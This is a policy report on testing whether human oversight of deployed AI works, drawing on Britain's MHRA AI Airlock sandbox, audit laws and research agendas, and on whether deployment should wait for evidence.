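Demand for AI auditors is growing faster than the means to test them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, from 2028 Illinois will require large frontier AI developers to have annual outside audits. California passed a law in September 2026 to designate independent verification organisations, though it does not require companies to use one. No institution yet accredits or certifies AI evaluators, so blind proficiency testing of AI auditors remains unproven.

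### Where research agendas disagree

Gaube and colleagues argue that human oversight needs a major research programme. They ask which signals reviewers need, when it is reasonable to make a person responsible for oversight, and what to do where meaningful oversight is impossible. They also worry that people who rely on AI lose the expertise they need to oversee it, a decline that a 14-week trial would miss.

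*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) sorts open problems by capacity (such as assessment, access, verification and security) and by target (data, computing power, models or deployment). Its list includes verifiable audits and access to user logs, but not the performance of human reviewers, and it excludes government use of AI. Reuel and colleagues stress that solving every problem on the list would not solve AI governance. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) cites an index in which AI developers scored 89% on average for reporting what their models can do, but only 15% for reporting the models' impacts.

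Researchers also disagree about which systems to study. Kalkar and colleagues complain that plans for independent evaluation concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and want evaluators to examine everyday systems in the settings where people use them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) prioritizes stable standards for validating medical AI. Manheim and Homewood raise the more basic question of whether meaningful supervision is possible in a given setting, because no existing method suffices for some systems.

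Hospitals, banks and benefits authorities would gain most from shared sets of seeded errors. These would show whether a particular team can supervise a particular system, which bears on both Gaube's questions and Manheim and Homewood's. Research on access and verification is more urgent for rented models and agents, which the deployer cannot inspect.

### What the AI Airlock has produced

In a regulatory sandbox, companies and a regulator test products and rules together under controlled conditions. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run one for medical AI, the AI Airlock, since April 2024. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products chosen from 51 applications. Four of the seven took part only in simulations, and the developers documented their own tests, so the results are more useful as leads for research than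 as independent proof.

The most instructive case is TORTUS, software that writes notes of medical consultations. One guardrail, meant to stop users manipulating the software, greatly reduced text outside the product's purpose in virtual tests. It had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the software. About 39% of real notes showed signs of such text without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them. The difference was presumably due to another safeguard, which removes invented content and worked in both settings. A regulator who saw only the virtual tests could have relied on the wrong safeguard.

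Workshop participants predicted that users would check reliable software less carefully over time, and suggested tracking review time and the extent of edits. These predictions led MHRA to recommend guidance on how to show that human oversight is meaningful and how to tell when it weakens. The Airlock also found that an AI judge is not enough on its own to check AI-written summaries.

Another product, Octopath, reportedly found 32% more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists did, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra cells were in fact dividing. If so, pathologists who overrode the software would make its results worse, and their readings could not serve as ground truth.

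The makers of a cancer test proposed a national reference dataset covering a range of laboratories, patients and borderline cases. Nobody has settled who would own it, keep it current or stop developers from training on it. The same questions would apply to a drift benchmark.

An outside evaluation found that participants valued the programme but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. The six months allowed for testing were too short, and technical experts suggested six to twelve months.

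### Money, data, liability and short-lived models

Public bodies pay for much of this work. Health Business' *MHRA secures funding to expand AI testing programme* reports that the Department of Health and Social Care will give the Airlock £1.2 million a year from 2026 to 2029. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge funding from research councils and ministries in several countries, the EU and a few private funders such as the Daimler and Benz Foundation. The benefits trial might cost £400,000, a third of the Airlock's annual budget, assuming three specialist staff at £100,000 each for a year and 2,300 hours of rechecks at about £40 an hour.

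Data can be harder to get than funding. Kalkar and colleagues report that Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer to extract data from its system and failed to give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely records. A benefits authority in that position could not even build the set of seeded errors. Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to share information with evaluators of deployed systems. They would also let evaluators report "insufficient evidence", so that a company gains nothing by withholding data.

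Liability discourages studies because a trial showing that a practice catches 60% of errors also gives evidence to anyone who sues over an error it missed. British law has not settled who pays for harm from medical AI. Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* reports that a taskforce chaired by a senior judge was preparing a legal statement on liability for AI harms. Regulators could help by promising not to penalise a deployer for poor trial results that it reports and acts on.

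Suppliers may replace a model before the study ends, because preparing the errors, running the benefits trial and analysing the results could take eight months. The authority can keep the software on one version for the 14 weeks of testing. If a new version arrives later, the authority can check whether the catch rate has held by testing officers on 100 new errors, which would measure the rate to within about nine percentage points. A conclusion about how to arrange review is also more likely to remain valid after an update than a figure for the model's accuracy.

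### Whether deployment should wait for the evidence

The case for waiting to deploy is strongest where the main safeguard is a human reviewer and nobody has measured how often reviewers catch the software's errors, because patients or claimants then bear an unknown risk and usually have no say. Early deployment can also make the evidence harder to collect, because no comparison group remains once every office uses the software.

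Delaying adoption also harms patients. AI-supported screening found more cancers in the MASAI trial, and women elsewhere miss that benefit while their health services wait. AI should also be compared with current practice, which has its own errors. Clinicians in the Airlock acknowledged that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. Some faults appear only in real use, as the TORTUS guardrail showed, so no system could meet a rule that demanded complete evidence beforehand.

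In September 2026, Britain's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that advises MHRA, proposed that new models start under close supervision and tight guardrails, and earn fuller authorisation by performing safely in real use. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to learner drivers' L-plates. The government has yet to respond. The head of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

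The proposal also relies on close supervision, which is unproven. During the supervised stage, a hospital should therefore measure how many deliberately planted errors its reviewers catch before it counts their approval as evidence that the model is safe. Early use on these terms is reasonable where the deployer can reverse a mistake and will learn of it soon, as with most benefit payments. The deployer can introduce the software office by office in random order, so that the offices still waiting serve as a comparison group. Where a mistake could kill or would stay hidden for years, the deployer should keep the system running silently until tests show that the reviewers or some other safeguard catch its serious errors.
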